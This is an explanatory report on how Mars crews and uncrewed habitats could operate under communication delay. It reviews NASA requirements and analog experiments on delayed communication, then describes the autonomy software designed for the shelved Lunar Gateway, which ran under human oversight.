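Mission control would concentrate on strategy and review. Its engineers could look for slow trends, test a repair on a copy of the equipment and consider what might fail next. They could also prepare advice for several possible outcomes, so that the crew would not need to consult them again after each test. For example, they could tell the crew which valve to try if the temperature rises and which to try if it falls.

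### What NASA requires so far

In a white paper, NASA (2023) expects crews to become more independent of mission control "by necessity" as they travel farther away. NASA's *2025 Architecture Concept Review* (2025) describes communication delays and blackouts as unavoidable, though careful design can reduce the blackouts. It calls for crew and system autonomy to be a major focus of planning.

Most of the details are still unsettled. The *Moon to Mars Architecture Definition Document* (Merancy, Grantier and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum of four people on the surface of Mars and leaves six as an option. It lists the longest acceptable break in communication with a crew as an open decision. NASA has also not decided which tasks a crew must be able to do without help from Earth, and this decision does not yet have the identification number that NASA gives to decisions it has begun to work on.

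The same document ranks 57 technology gaps by priority. Software to diagnose faults and support decisions is 18th, trustworthy software for planning and decisions is 33rd, autonomous monitoring is 34th, and medical capabilities for deep space are 46th. The ranking partly reflects how soon NASA needs each technology, and much of the list concerns the Moon, where mission control can still help within seconds. But work that starts late may not be ready in time to influence the design of the first Mars ship, and sensors and accessible parts are difficult to add once it is built.

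Merancy and colleagues want planning software that can make decisions without people and explain those decisions, or at least let people inspect its reasoning. They write that existing technology cannot make such decisions in a way that earns enough trust.

NASA's general human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before it carries astronauts, already call for the functions that keep a crew alive to work without communication with Earth. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) covers certification for deep-space missions specifically. Keeping essential equipment running is a lower standard than enabling a crew of four to diagnose why it failed.

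Flight rules, the decisions that NASA agrees on before a mission, would also need to change. Station crews can ask mission control what a rule means or whether it fits an unusual case. Valinia and colleagues conclude from talks with astronauts and flight operations staff that Mars crews must understand why each rule exists, because they may have to apply it in situations that nobody foresaw. They also write that the commander's authority becomes absolute when there is no time to consult Earth.

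### Can four people replace a control room?

A crew would have much less expertise than mission control. Valinia and colleagues estimate that the space station's ground team has about 660 years of combined experience with specific systems. Four typical astronauts would have about 91 years of relevant work experience between them, spread across fields from plumbing to orbital mechanics. To cover the ground team's monitoring and urgent work, each astronaut would have to replace between 8 and 21 people.

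Other isolated groups provide little evidence that a Mars crew could manage alone, because a Mars crew would have few experts and be away for a long time. Nuclear submarines operate for long periods without contact, but Valinia and colleagues note that they carry 50 to 100 relevant experts. Climbers on Everest have few experts but are away for a short time. A Mars crew might also have to split up. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* considers a mission in which part of the crew lands and the rest stays in orbit, which could leave two people in each place.

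This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a crew would not need to do everything the ground does. Controllers also support a very complex station, and much of their work can wait an hour. A ship with fewer parts, repairable equipment and valves that astronauts can reach would require less expertise. A crew of six would also help, but the extra people would need more food, water and living space, and all six together would have only 96 waking hours per day.

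Software could do more of the monitoring, but it would create new problems. Suppose a ship has two serious failures per year and its software detects both, but also raises a false alarm every two weeks. Only 2 of its 28 warnings that year would be real. The crew might start to ignore them, or waste hours checking each one. Valinia and colleagues also cite US Air Force researchers who found that intelligent systems could increase the need for staff, because more people had to step in when the systems behaved in ways their operators did not understand.

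The study's forecast, made in early 2022, was that AI probably would not take over human problem-solving in time for NASA's planned missions. This now looks too pessimistic, since AI systems have become much better at long technical tasks. The study's practical objections have held up better. Processors that can withstand radiation are slow, and a new ship has few past failures to learn from. NASA would also have to test how well a crew and its software work together under pressure, which is harder than testing either alone.

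Mission control might also keep authority it has promised to give up. Station astronauts often pause to ask the ground when a procedure reaches a conditional step. On Mars, a crew following a procedure with five such questions would spend at least 200 minutes waiting for answers. If NASA only renamed the commander's role and kept the old procedures, each question would cause an unplanned hold.

The delay makes it hard for the ground to take back control during an emergency. The ground can still limit the crew beforehand, by requiring approval for certain actions or by not providing the data and controls the crew would need. Failing to provide these is more likely to happen by accident. According to Valinia and colleagues, past programmes often postponed tools for crews because the ground could do the work instead, and nobody at NASA is clearly responsible for making crews independent.

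The first month of the flight, when a reply still takes less than a minute, would be a good time to practise. Controllers could let the crew handle simulated failures alone and step in only if something went wrong. They would learn which instructions were unclear and which readings the crew could not find, while there was still time to send better procedures and software.

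## Experiments with crews under communication delay

No crew has yet travelled far enough for the delay to rule out conversation with Earth, so researchers simulate the delay by holding back messages for a set time. They do this aboard the space station or in analog missions, which reproduce some conditions of a distant flight, such as isolation. A crew at Mars may wait 40 minutes for an answer from Earth, and researchers need experiments to find out whether a crew will act without that answer and whether controllers will be comfortable if it does.

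*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 20 years of this research. Of the 52 experiments it examined, only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and measured the effects of delay. Eleven of those tested whether delay caused problems, and four tested remedies. The table lists the main studies discussed below.

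| Study | People | Length | Delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 3 astronauts, 18 ground staff | Ten tasks | 50 seconds |
| Autonomous Mission Operations, in a mock-up habitat, 2012 | Four crews of four, eight control positions | Two hours per run | 50 seconds and 5 minutes |
| NEEMO 16, in an undersea habitat, 2012 | Crew and ground control | Three tasks | 5 and 10 minutes |
| Mars-500 pilot study, in a Moscow test chamber, 2009 | Crew of six | 105 days | 20 minutes |
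| Mars-500 full mission, 2010–11 | Crew of six | 520 days | Up to about 12 minutes |
| CHAPEA 2, in a mock Mars habitat, 2025–26 | Crew of four | 378 days | Up to about 22 minutes |

### How delay breaks up a conversation

In ordinary conversation, a "yes" answers the question that came just before it. With a delay, other messages can come in between. Suppose the delay is five minutes each way and an astronaut has two questions about valves:

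| Time | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The astronaut asks whether to close valve A. | |
| 10:05 | | The question arrives. |
| 10:06 | Having heard nothing, the astronaut asks again. | Controllers answer yes. |
| 10:08 | The astronaut asks whether to open valve B. | |
| 10:11 | The answer about valve A arrives. | The repeated question arrives. Controllers assume their answer got lost and say yes again. |
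| 10:16 | The second yes arrives. The astronaut takes it as the answer about valve B and opens it. | Controllers are still discussing valve B. |

Repeated questions like this one are common. According to SF State's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges*, after about six minutes people start to worry that their message did not arrive, and they send it again.

People also forget details while they wait for a reply. In the Autonomous Mission Operations tests, one crew member had to write everything down because mission control might ask to hear it again minutes later. Others started a new task while they waited for an answer about the old one, then had to find their place again.

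Messages that must pass through several people are more likely to get lost when communication is delayed. HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, is a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live in isolation. Karasinski and colleagues cite an experiment there in which people had to route messages between teams. Four out of five messages reached their destination without a delay, but only one in five did with a three-minute delay.

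### Fifty seconds aboard the space station

The most realistic test took place on the International Space Station. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes ten tasks, each lasting at least an hour and involving two or more astronauts. Four of the tasks had a 50-second delay each way in voice, text and video. After every task, the astronauts and ground staff rated their performance, their mood and how well they had understood each other.

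In *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, Palinkas, Chou and colleagues originally proposed a larger study of 16 tasks, half of them with a delay. But NASA's operations staff worried about the schedule and about dangerous work without timely help, which made it hard to find enough suitable tasks. The staff also suggested the 50-second limit on the delay, though even the shortest delay at Mars is almost four times as long.

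The crew completed every task, with no significant harm to the station's operations. But according to Karasinski and colleagues, ratings of crew well-being and communication quality were significantly lower under delay, and participants reported stress and frustration.

The delay may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks also differed. Three of the six tasks without a delay were scientific experiments, while none of the delayed tasks were. Two of the delayed tasks were equipment repair or maintenance, which may be more frustrating even without a delay. Only weekly cleaning was done both with and without a delay.

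The astronauts thought the test was too easy. They wanted tasks that needed more conversation, and some that were urgent. One suggested delaying all communication for a day to see how a late start on one task "trickles through the day".

### Planning and fault tools in a mock spacecraft

NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project could test emergencies because its spacecraft was a mock-up in Houston. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes crews made up of a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. Each crew worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, such as filling a water tank, inspecting the hull by camera and replacing air filters. In some runs a valve and a power converter failed, and in others a crew member acted out a medical problem.

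The team compared two ways of working. In the first, crews had voice links, static procedure documents and simple alarms, much like those on the space station. The second added:

- text messages
- electronic procedures that tracked each step and showed it to mission control
- software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure

Crews rated their workload on a ten-point scale, where 3 or below is satisfactory. The average rose from 3.25 at a 50-second delay to 4.1 at five minutes with the ordinary tools, but fell slightly with the new ones, a change that was not statistically significant. Both crews and controllers found coordination easier with the new tools.

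For the crews, the correlation between coordination and workload ratings also weakened, from 0.43 with the ordinary tools to 0.29 with the new ones. Frank and colleagues say they would expect this if crews were acting more independently. For controllers, the correlation stayed at 0.51.

The delay had little effect on the work itself. Crews finished about one activity fewer with a five-minute delay than with a 50-second delay, and the tools made no clear difference. Frank and colleagues think the participants had spare capacity and tried harder. The mock-up was much simpler than a real spacecraft, and participants rated its realism at 3.1 out of 5.

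Practice, rather than the new tools, could explain part of the improvement in the ratings. The crews completed all the runs with ordinary tools before repeating the same combinations of delay and scenario with the new ones. The team also introduced all the new tools together, so nobody can tell which ones helped most.

A separate laboratory test supports using fault software. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan and colleagues (2022) measured a mental workload of about 46 with the assistant and 66 without it, a 31% reduction. Participants' situational awareness improved only marginally.

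### Is ten minutes worse than five?

NASA Extreme Environment Mission Operations (NEEMO) sends crews to Aquarius, a habitat on the seabed off Florida. On the 13-day NEEMO 15 mission, Palinkas and colleagues planned to increase the communication delay from 30 seconds to 20 minutes to find out where it starts to do serious harm. Bad weather ended the experiment after 2 of its 12 tasks, one with no delay and the other with a 30-second delay.

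The NEEMO 16 crew tried three demanding tasks with no communication delay, a five-minute delay and a ten-minute delay. They considered a five-minute delay equivalent to having no contact. One participant said, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own".

The first few minutes of an emergency matter most, and even a five-minute delay prevents a reply in that time. This is true even though an hour allows up to six exchanges with a five-minute delay and only one with a 20-minute delay. In the NEEMO 16 task with a five-minute delay, the crew had to treat a simulated lionfish sting. Palinkas and colleagues write that the delay in reaching the flight surgeon compromised the patient's safety. Controllers were also responding to what the crew had been doing several minutes earlier.

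In a field study on volcanic terrain, explorers reported little or no difference between communication delays of five and ten minutes. Controllers were often more "frantic" at five minutes because they still hoped to influence what the explorers did next. At ten minutes, they accepted that they could not and worked more calmly.

Conversation may suffer most of the damage in the first few minutes of delay. After that, extra minutes matter mainly for decisions that can wait for one or two exchanges. This fits the Houston tests, where crew workload rose between delays of 50 seconds and five minutes, but the experiment meant to find the threshold never reached it.

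### Rules for slow conversations

Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier and Ute Fischer, developed rules for talking across a delay. Each message states when the sender transmitted it and the earliest time a reply could arrive:

earliest reply = time sent + round-trip time + time needed to decide

In the valve example, the answer to a question sent at 10:08 cannot arrive before 10:18, even if controllers decide instantly. An astronaut who knew this would not have taken the "yes" at 10:16 as permission to open valve B. Knowing the ten-minute minimum would also have discouraged the astronaut from repeating the question at 10:06.

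Senders should also put everything the recipient needs into one message, since each follow-up question adds another round-trip delay. Naming the topic or numbering the messages helps people match answers to questions. SF State reports that NASA had begun using an automated text system in its simulations to state sending and reply times.

Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, tested such protocols in NEEMO and HERA. Crews trained in the protocols rated their contact with mission control about as effective on days with delay as on days without it. Untrained crews rated it considerably worse. Controllers also complained that some crews, apparently the untrained ones, followed procedures poorly and needed time-consuming help.

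These results suggest the rules helped, but they are mostly people's ratings of their conversations. They do not measure how much faster or more accurately a trained crew would repair a ship.

Text probably helps more than any rule for spoken messages, since the crew can read it when convenient and check it later. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, teams took longer to repair simulated failures under delay, and groups that communicated by voice accounted for most of the extra time. Text can also add work for mission control. In the Houston tests, some controllers complained that they had to watch two chat windows as well as listen to the voice channels.

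Teams that work more slowly do not always perform worse. In Fischer and Mosier's experiment, teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs. Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing for Mars*, found that HERA participants spent longer on their tasks under delay or in isolation. More time on tasks was associated with stronger information-sharing networks, which predicted better performance under delay but not with live communication.

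Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues (2026) write in *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* that effective ways to reduce the effects of communication delay are scarce.

### Months of isolation

In the main Mars-500 mission, six men spent 520 days in a sealed chamber in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes large differences between the men. They slept an average of 7.4 hours a day, and most slept more as the mission went on. But the man with the highest stress ratings developed insomnia, slept less over time and was the only one whose alertness suffered. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another.

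Another paper, *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, links the Mars-500 results to "detachment", in which a crew becomes less attached to the people outside and may start to resist mission control's recommendations. This could be dangerous on a real mission, because the recommendations might draw on knowledge that nobody on board has.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from delay. NEK, the chamber complex that housed Mars-500, later hosted the joint American and Russian SIRIUS isolation studies. In one NEK study, Fischer and Mosier found that delay had little effect on how united the crew felt with mission control. That feeling may instead have declined with time, especially after the midpoint. Crews may lose patience with a remote mission control even without delay.

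Delay also limits crews' contact with their families. Crew members and researchers told Karasinski and colleagues that email works at Mars-like delays, but that people miss hearing voices, and they treasure recordings. Some crew members felt severely lonely. HERA crews normally have a private family conference once a week, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. The station experiment did not delay personal calls because NASA's operations staff and Astronaut Office objected.

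The second mission of CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog), NASA's latest long simulation, ended on 31 October 2026. In *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, Loggins (2026) writes that four volunteers lived for 378 days without windows or real-time calls to family and friends. Their habitat in Houston covered 1,700 square feet (about 158 square metres), according to Adkison (2026) in *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston*.

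The crew then faced two weeks of debriefs, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026). The first CHAPEA crew also stayed for 378 days, in 2023 and 2024, so two crews have now finished such a mission. Without a period of live contact for comparison, researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the communication delay from those of confinement, limited food and boredom.

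### Crews with more authority

Several experiments suggest that crews like making more decisions themselves. The 105-day Mars-500 pilot study is weak evidence for this, because the communication delay began at the same time as the crew gained more freedom to plan.

NEEMO 14 tested authority more directly. In the low-autonomy phase, mission control set the objectives and the crew had no say, while in the high-autonomy phase the crew set them. Palinkas and colleagues report better cohesion, performance and teamwork with high autonomy. But the crew did the low-autonomy tasks on days 4 and 6 and the high-autonomy tasks on days 10 and 11, when it had more practice. The researchers wanted to repeat the study with more people.

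Participants interviewed by Karasinski and colleagues said that delay reduced distractions and micromanagement. Crews also relied more on each other, which brought them closer. More freedom may therefore make up for some of the frustration of slow communication, at least for people who chose to take part.

Controllers had a less pleasant experience. Palinkas and colleagues mention possible negative effects on controllers' mood in analog studies from 2008 to 2010. In Mosier and Fischer's tests, controllers said that delay reduced their ability to assert themselves with the crew. In the Houston tests, better displays gave controllers more to watch. Even with the new tools, their workload tended to be higher at a five-minute delay than at 50 seconds, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

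Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, studied controllers during a 21-day simulation, with a delay of 20 minutes each way for part of it:

| | Live | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left incomplete | None | 16.7% |
| Record forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
| Workload rating, normal tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Workload rating, problem tasks | 52.8 | 58.7 |

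The delay raised workload ratings by about 5 or 6 points, while an unexpected problem raised them by about 19 or 20. With a delay, controllers left a third of the problem tasks and an eighth of the normal tasks incomplete. Their stress did not change significantly.

All this is evidence of strain among controllers more than of opposition to the crew's authority. Controllers seem to dislike being responsible for a crew they cannot follow or influence in time. They may accept a crew's authority more easily if they are no longer expected to supervise every step.

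### How far the results apply to Mars

Most of these experiments probably underestimate the effect of delay. In the station study, controllers still received live data from the station's equipment, so they could see a fault as it happened. On a Mars mission, that data would be as late as the crew's messages. NASA also excluded dangerous work from the test. Frank and colleagues write that their results underestimate the effect, especially during a serious failure in a critical phase of flight.

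Participants on Earth also know that help is close. A volunteer in Houston can leave, and staff would stop the simulation if someone became seriously ill. An Aquarius crew cannot surface immediately, because divers who live at that depth need many hours to decompress safely, but doctors and rescuers are still nearby. A crew that believes a failure could kill it might take fewer risks or decide faster than volunteers would.

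Some weaknesses could instead exaggerate the harm from delay. The station crew had only four delayed tasks and so had little time to adapt, whereas a Mars crew would have months to learn which questions are worth asking. The interviews are evidence against this, though, since participants described the effects as cumulative and said that people overestimate their ability to cope with delay.

Small samples make it hard to settle such questions. The station's results come from one crew of three. A study of stress and social support that combined 13 HERA crews and two SIRIUS crews still had only 64 people. Parisi, a NASA researcher, says that studies also lack controls and define terms such as "contingency" inconsistently.

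Astronauts, divers and volunteers all found coordination harder under communication delay, and the agreement across these different settings gives the finding some support. The evidence that delay makes crews fail at important tasks is much weaker, partly because few experiments gave crews tasks hard enough that they might fail.

### What people did before the answer came

In the Houston tests, one crew member followed a procedure that the fault software had recommended and reported that "the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure". A controller wrote that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". The crew's choice could not have been predicted from the signal delay alone. Station astronauts often pause to ask the ground, and this crew could have waited ten minutes for approval, but it trusted the software enough to act.

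Controllers were more confident and asked fewer questions when they could follow each step of the crew's procedures, even several minutes late. The total time spent talking and texting was also lower than in runs with ordinary tools. Spacecraft could be designed to send the same record to Earth automatically, without making the crew wait for a reply.

Karasinski and colleagues report that HERA crews also ignored advice from mission control if it was out of date or unrelated to their current task. This may be good judgement or an early form of the detachment that researchers described after Mars-500. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to record whether the ignored advice was right.

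Researchers also need to test whether crews trust software when they shouldn't. More than 70% of the participants in Josan and colleagues' experiment considered the Daphne-AT assistant reliable and trustworthy, but that trust is useful only if people can recognise a bad recommendation. A future experiment could occasionally give the crew a wrong diagnosis when a correction from Earth would take 20 minutes to arrive, and record whether anyone on board questioned the diagnosis.

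## The Lunar Gateway and other habitats without a crew

A spacecraft built for astronauts may be unoccupied for most of its life. During that time, its power, cooling and air systems still need attention, but nobody is on board to replace a fuse or patch a pipe. NASA designed the Lunar Gateway, a small station that would have orbited the Moon, to do much of this work by itself. Communication delay doesn't explain the design, since a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. NASA shelved the station in March 2026, but its plans describe in detail how a habitat might maintain these systems without a crew.

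### Twenty-one days without Earth

Gateway would have housed up to four astronauts for about 30 days at a time. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected Gateway to be empty for 11 months of the year, and sometimes for as long as three years. They did not consider it the hardest case for autonomy, because they expected contact with the Moon to be frequent and quick.

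According to Anderson and Badger (2024), in *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, Gateway's finished software was supposed to run normal operations for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even if equipment failed. The Register had reported the same goal in 2019.

According to *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration* (Anderson, Fuller and Olansen, 2023), engineers sized the station's data storage for a 21-day communication outage so that it would resemble a Mars mission. Gateway's 6.5-day orbit would not have blocked contact for that long, but the solar conjunction of January 2026 interrupted contact with Mars for about three weeks.

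The first version of the software would not have met the goal. At launch it would mainly have handled faults, with only the planning ability needed to do so. The station would also have needed regular updates from Earth to maintain its orbit. Anderson and colleagues list fully independent navigation only as a possible upgrade.

### A manager for the whole station

Several companies and space agencies were building Gateway's modules, and some wanted to reuse software from earlier spacecraft. NASA therefore planned a hierarchy instead of one program that controlled all the equipment. Each module had a manager for its own subsystems, such as power and life support, and a program called the Vehicle System Manager coordinated the modules. Anderson and colleagues describe it as "orchestrating (but not directly controlling)" the station's activities.

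| | Subsystems and module managers | Vehicle System Manager | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Fix what they can and report the rest | Handles faults that affect several modules | Repair hardware and take over if necessary |
| Resources | Run their own equipment | Divides shared resources, such as power, between modules | Set the mission's needs |
| Schedules | Carry out commands | Runs the timeline and, in later versions, replans it | Write and check the timeline on Earth |

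Information moved up and down this hierarchy but normally not sideways. Life support, for example, could get the power status of a circuit only through the manager above both systems. This kept each program simpler but could be too slow for some faults. Refuelling was the main example, because a problem in one module might require another to react at once. Transferring xenon for the electric engines would have taken weeks, too long for people to direct every step from Earth.

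Commands from Earth entered at the top and passed down through the same levels. The crew or ground controllers could also turn down what Badger and colleagues call an "autonomy dial". Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) write that the software would be fully autonomous only when the station had no crew and no active ground control. With a crew aboard and full monitoring from Earth, it would only give advice, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023).

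The dial limited the software's power to issue commands, but the software would keep checking data and planning, so anyone who took over would have an up-to-date picture of the station. People also kept control of the overall schedule, because they wrote the timelines and tested them in simulation before sending them up for the software to run.

### A tripped circuit

Badger and colleagues tested an early version of this hierarchy on a simulated spacecraft. One test began with a power failure while an Orion crew capsule was approaching to dock:

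1. **Detection.** A circuit tripped, cutting power to some experiments and to a monitor that measured the cabin air. The power software detected the trip. The life-support software detected that the monitor had stopped, but could not tell whether it was broken or had lost power.
2. **Isolation.** Both programs reported to the manager above them, which connected the two problems. It told life support to wait while the power software tried to fix the circuit.
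3. **Failed recovery.** Resetting the circuit did not work, because one of the experiments was drawing too much current.
4. **Recovery.** The manager turned off that experiment and ordered another reset. The air monitor started working again.

Under a flight rule, Orion could not pass certain hold points unless the cabin air was acceptable. The Vehicle System Manager therefore paused the docking until the monitor recovered, then let it continue.

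None of these steps required manual work, but the faulty experiment was still switched off, and someone would have to open it and replace the damaged part. That repair could wait for the next crew, but repairing a failed pump with no spare might be too urgent to wait.

The second test, a slow coolant leak into the cabin, requires physical repairs sooner than the first. The leak raised the humidity, and the system warmed the cabin to compensate. During an eclipse, the extra heating could reveal that some battery cells had deteriorated. Software can detect such a leak from the falling coolant level and may be able to close a valve, but it cannot patch the pipe or replace the cells.

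### A failed engine

The Vehicle System Manager also had to work out how a fault would affect the rest of the schedule. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype and its tests on failures around an engine burn. The main engine had two independent control paths, so losing one left the engine working but without a backup. The software could try to recover from a fault three times before treating it as permanent. If both paths failed, the station had to use weaker engines, which needed an hour to do what the main engine did in four minutes.

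That change affected an experiment hours later. The burn and the experiment each had to take place during a time-limited "thermal excursion", and the two excursions had to be at least ten hours apart. Scientists wanted the half-hour experiment to end before a large antenna on Earth went out of view, 690 minutes after ignition.

| | Main engine | Weaker engines |
|---|---|---|
| Burn ends | 4 min | 60 min |
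| Earliest start of experiment | 604 min | 660 min |
| Earliest end of experiment | 634 min | 690 min |
| Time to spare | 56 min | None |

The prototype could calculate such effects and rearrange the remaining tasks. It repaired a plan people had made in advance rather than writing a new one, which made the problem much easier. NASA reports that a demonstration of the technology successfully handled about a dozen variations.

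Getting the real modules to work together would have been harder. In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger warn that the Vehicle System Manager and the module managers might interact in unexpected ways. Until late in the project, the Vehicle System Manager's developers could test it only against simplified versions of the other managers.

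To reduce this risk, they wrote "contracts" for the programs. Each contract listed what a program could assume about its inputs and what it had to guarantee in return. For example, a program might accept power readings only between 0 and 100. If a reading fell outside that range, the program could stop, or give up some performance and keep only its safety guarantees.

### Robots as caretakers

NASA planned to use robots for maintenance outside Gateway, mainly Canada's Canadarm3. But a robot can replace a part only if the part has handles and connections the robot can use. Anderson and colleagues report that some parts meant to last 15 years without maintenance turned out to be less reliable than expected. Adapting them for robots so late would have added cost, weight and delay.

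NASA had only prepared for a possible robot inside the station. Engineers were keeping paths clear, planning access to power and adding visual markers to help it find its way.

The research project ISAAC (Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking) tested what such robots might do. It used Astrobees, cube-shaped robots that fly inside the International Space Station. In one simulated fault, an Astrobee named Bumble found a sock blocking an air vent and had to call for help because it could not remove the sock. NASA reports that Bumble later mapped part of a module despite loose cables and simulated interruptions in contact, with some help from ground operators.

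In another test, two Astrobees surveyed two of the station's modules together. In a further ISAAC demonstration, which NASA says took place only in a software simulation, an Astrobee carried cargo bags to a humanoid robot, Robonaut, which stowed them in a supply ship.

These tests are good evidence that robots can do inspections. A moving camera can find a blocked vent that no fixed sensor covers, and people on Earth can then decide what to do. There is much weaker evidence that robots can make repairs. Bumble could do every step of the blocked-vent test except clear the sock from the vent, which takes an astronaut a few seconds.

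### What happened to Gateway

On 24 March 2026, NASA announced that it would build a base near the Moon's south pole, according to its *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026). Carlos Garcia-Galan, formerly a senior Gateway manager, said the station was "not required to accomplish our primary objectives", as quoted in The Space Review.

That same week, engineers presented Gateway's software at a workshop in Maryland. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) described how the station would respond to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. Gateway's planner would build the response from simpler actions stored as data. The team recommended this approach when a tight schedule limits changes to the flight software.

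In April NASA told Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the living module that contained two of the three computers for the Vehicle System Manager. The module had widespread corrosion. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) cites the inspector general's estimate that Gateway could not have started operating before 2032.

The station's hardware may be put to other uses. Northrop Grumman is adapting HALO's technology for three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. The power and propulsion module will become the core of a nuclear-electric propulsion test, according to hashmag.gr's *Η NASA ζήτησε από τη Northrop Grumman να σταματήσει την εργασία*. Boucher (2026) reports in *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future* that in November Canada was still considering what to do with Canadarm3.

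The future of the Vehicle System Manager, the program that would have managed the whole station, is less clear. NASA does not appear to have announced a new mission for it. Northrop Grumman lists autonomy among the technologies its demonstrations will reuse, but this could mean the module's own software.

### Habitats waiting at Mars

A Mars mission might send a habitat to the surface before its crew, or leave a ship in orbit while the crew lands. Many faults are less urgent when nobody is aboard, but Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, identifies two main reasons why such vehicles still need autonomy: some faults become dangerous quickly, and delay and low data rates make it harder for people on Earth to know what is happening.

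An air leak illustrates both sides. Air at room temperature escapes into a vacuum at roughly 200 cubic metres per second for each square metre of hole, so

time to lose a tenth of the air ≈ 0.105 × volume / (200 m/s × area of hole)

A habitat with 100 cubic metres of air would lose a tenth of it in about 19 hours through a hole 1 millimetre wide, or in about 45 minutes through a 5-millimetre hole. Near the Moon, controllers could respond to either leak. At Mars's greatest distance, the larger leak would release a tenth of the air before a reply could arrive, even if controllers answered immediately.

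That loss would not hurt anyone in an empty habitat, but the habitat might not carry enough spare air to replace what leaked, and some equipment may need air for cooling. The software could seal off the leaking section only if the hatches had motors or people had closed them beforehand. Decisions that engineers make years before launch, such as whether to fit those motors, may therefore matter as much as the software's diagnosis.

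Even an empty habitat cannot always rely on safe mode. If it turned off its heaters to save power, for example, its water pipes could freeze.

If a surface habitat fails before the crew leaves Earth, NASA can postpone the flight, but if the ship in Mars orbit fails while its crew is on the surface, they may have no way home. The astronauts could send the ship commands with almost no delay, but they would be few and busy, so it would need to recover from more faults by itself.

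A habitat sent to Mars one launch opportunity before its crew would wait about 26 months and pass through a solar conjunction, during which it would have to operate for three weeks without help from Earth. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) still describes autonomous control of complex, safety-critical spacecraft as a significant technology gap.

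### Cost, Mars or necessity

Anderson and Badger give three reasons for Gateway's autonomy: outages when Earth cannot intervene, preparation for long delays on later missions, and lower operating costs. Only the outages made autonomy necessary at the Moon, and only for a small part of the design. The station had to survive an unexpected loss of contact and react quickly to some faults. For almost everything else, controllers on Earth could have monitored it, as they do the International Space Station.

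That would have been expensive, since keeping even ten people on duty around the clock for the 11 empty months would take about 80,000 hours of work a year. Anderson and colleagues say the software was meant to reduce the time operators had to be available. Cost is therefore a good explanation for letting the station run its own timeline and recover from common faults.

Saving staff hours does not explain the 21 days, because a station that could manage alone over a weekend would already save many of them. Anderson and colleagues write that the autonomy requirements "were driven by goals to make Mars-forward investments", and this probably best explains the most demanding parts of the design.

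Gateway would have been a good place to make that investment, because controllers could have left it alone for three weeks and still stepped in within seconds if the software made a mistake. Habitats at the planned Moon base could offer the same opportunity if they stand empty between crews.
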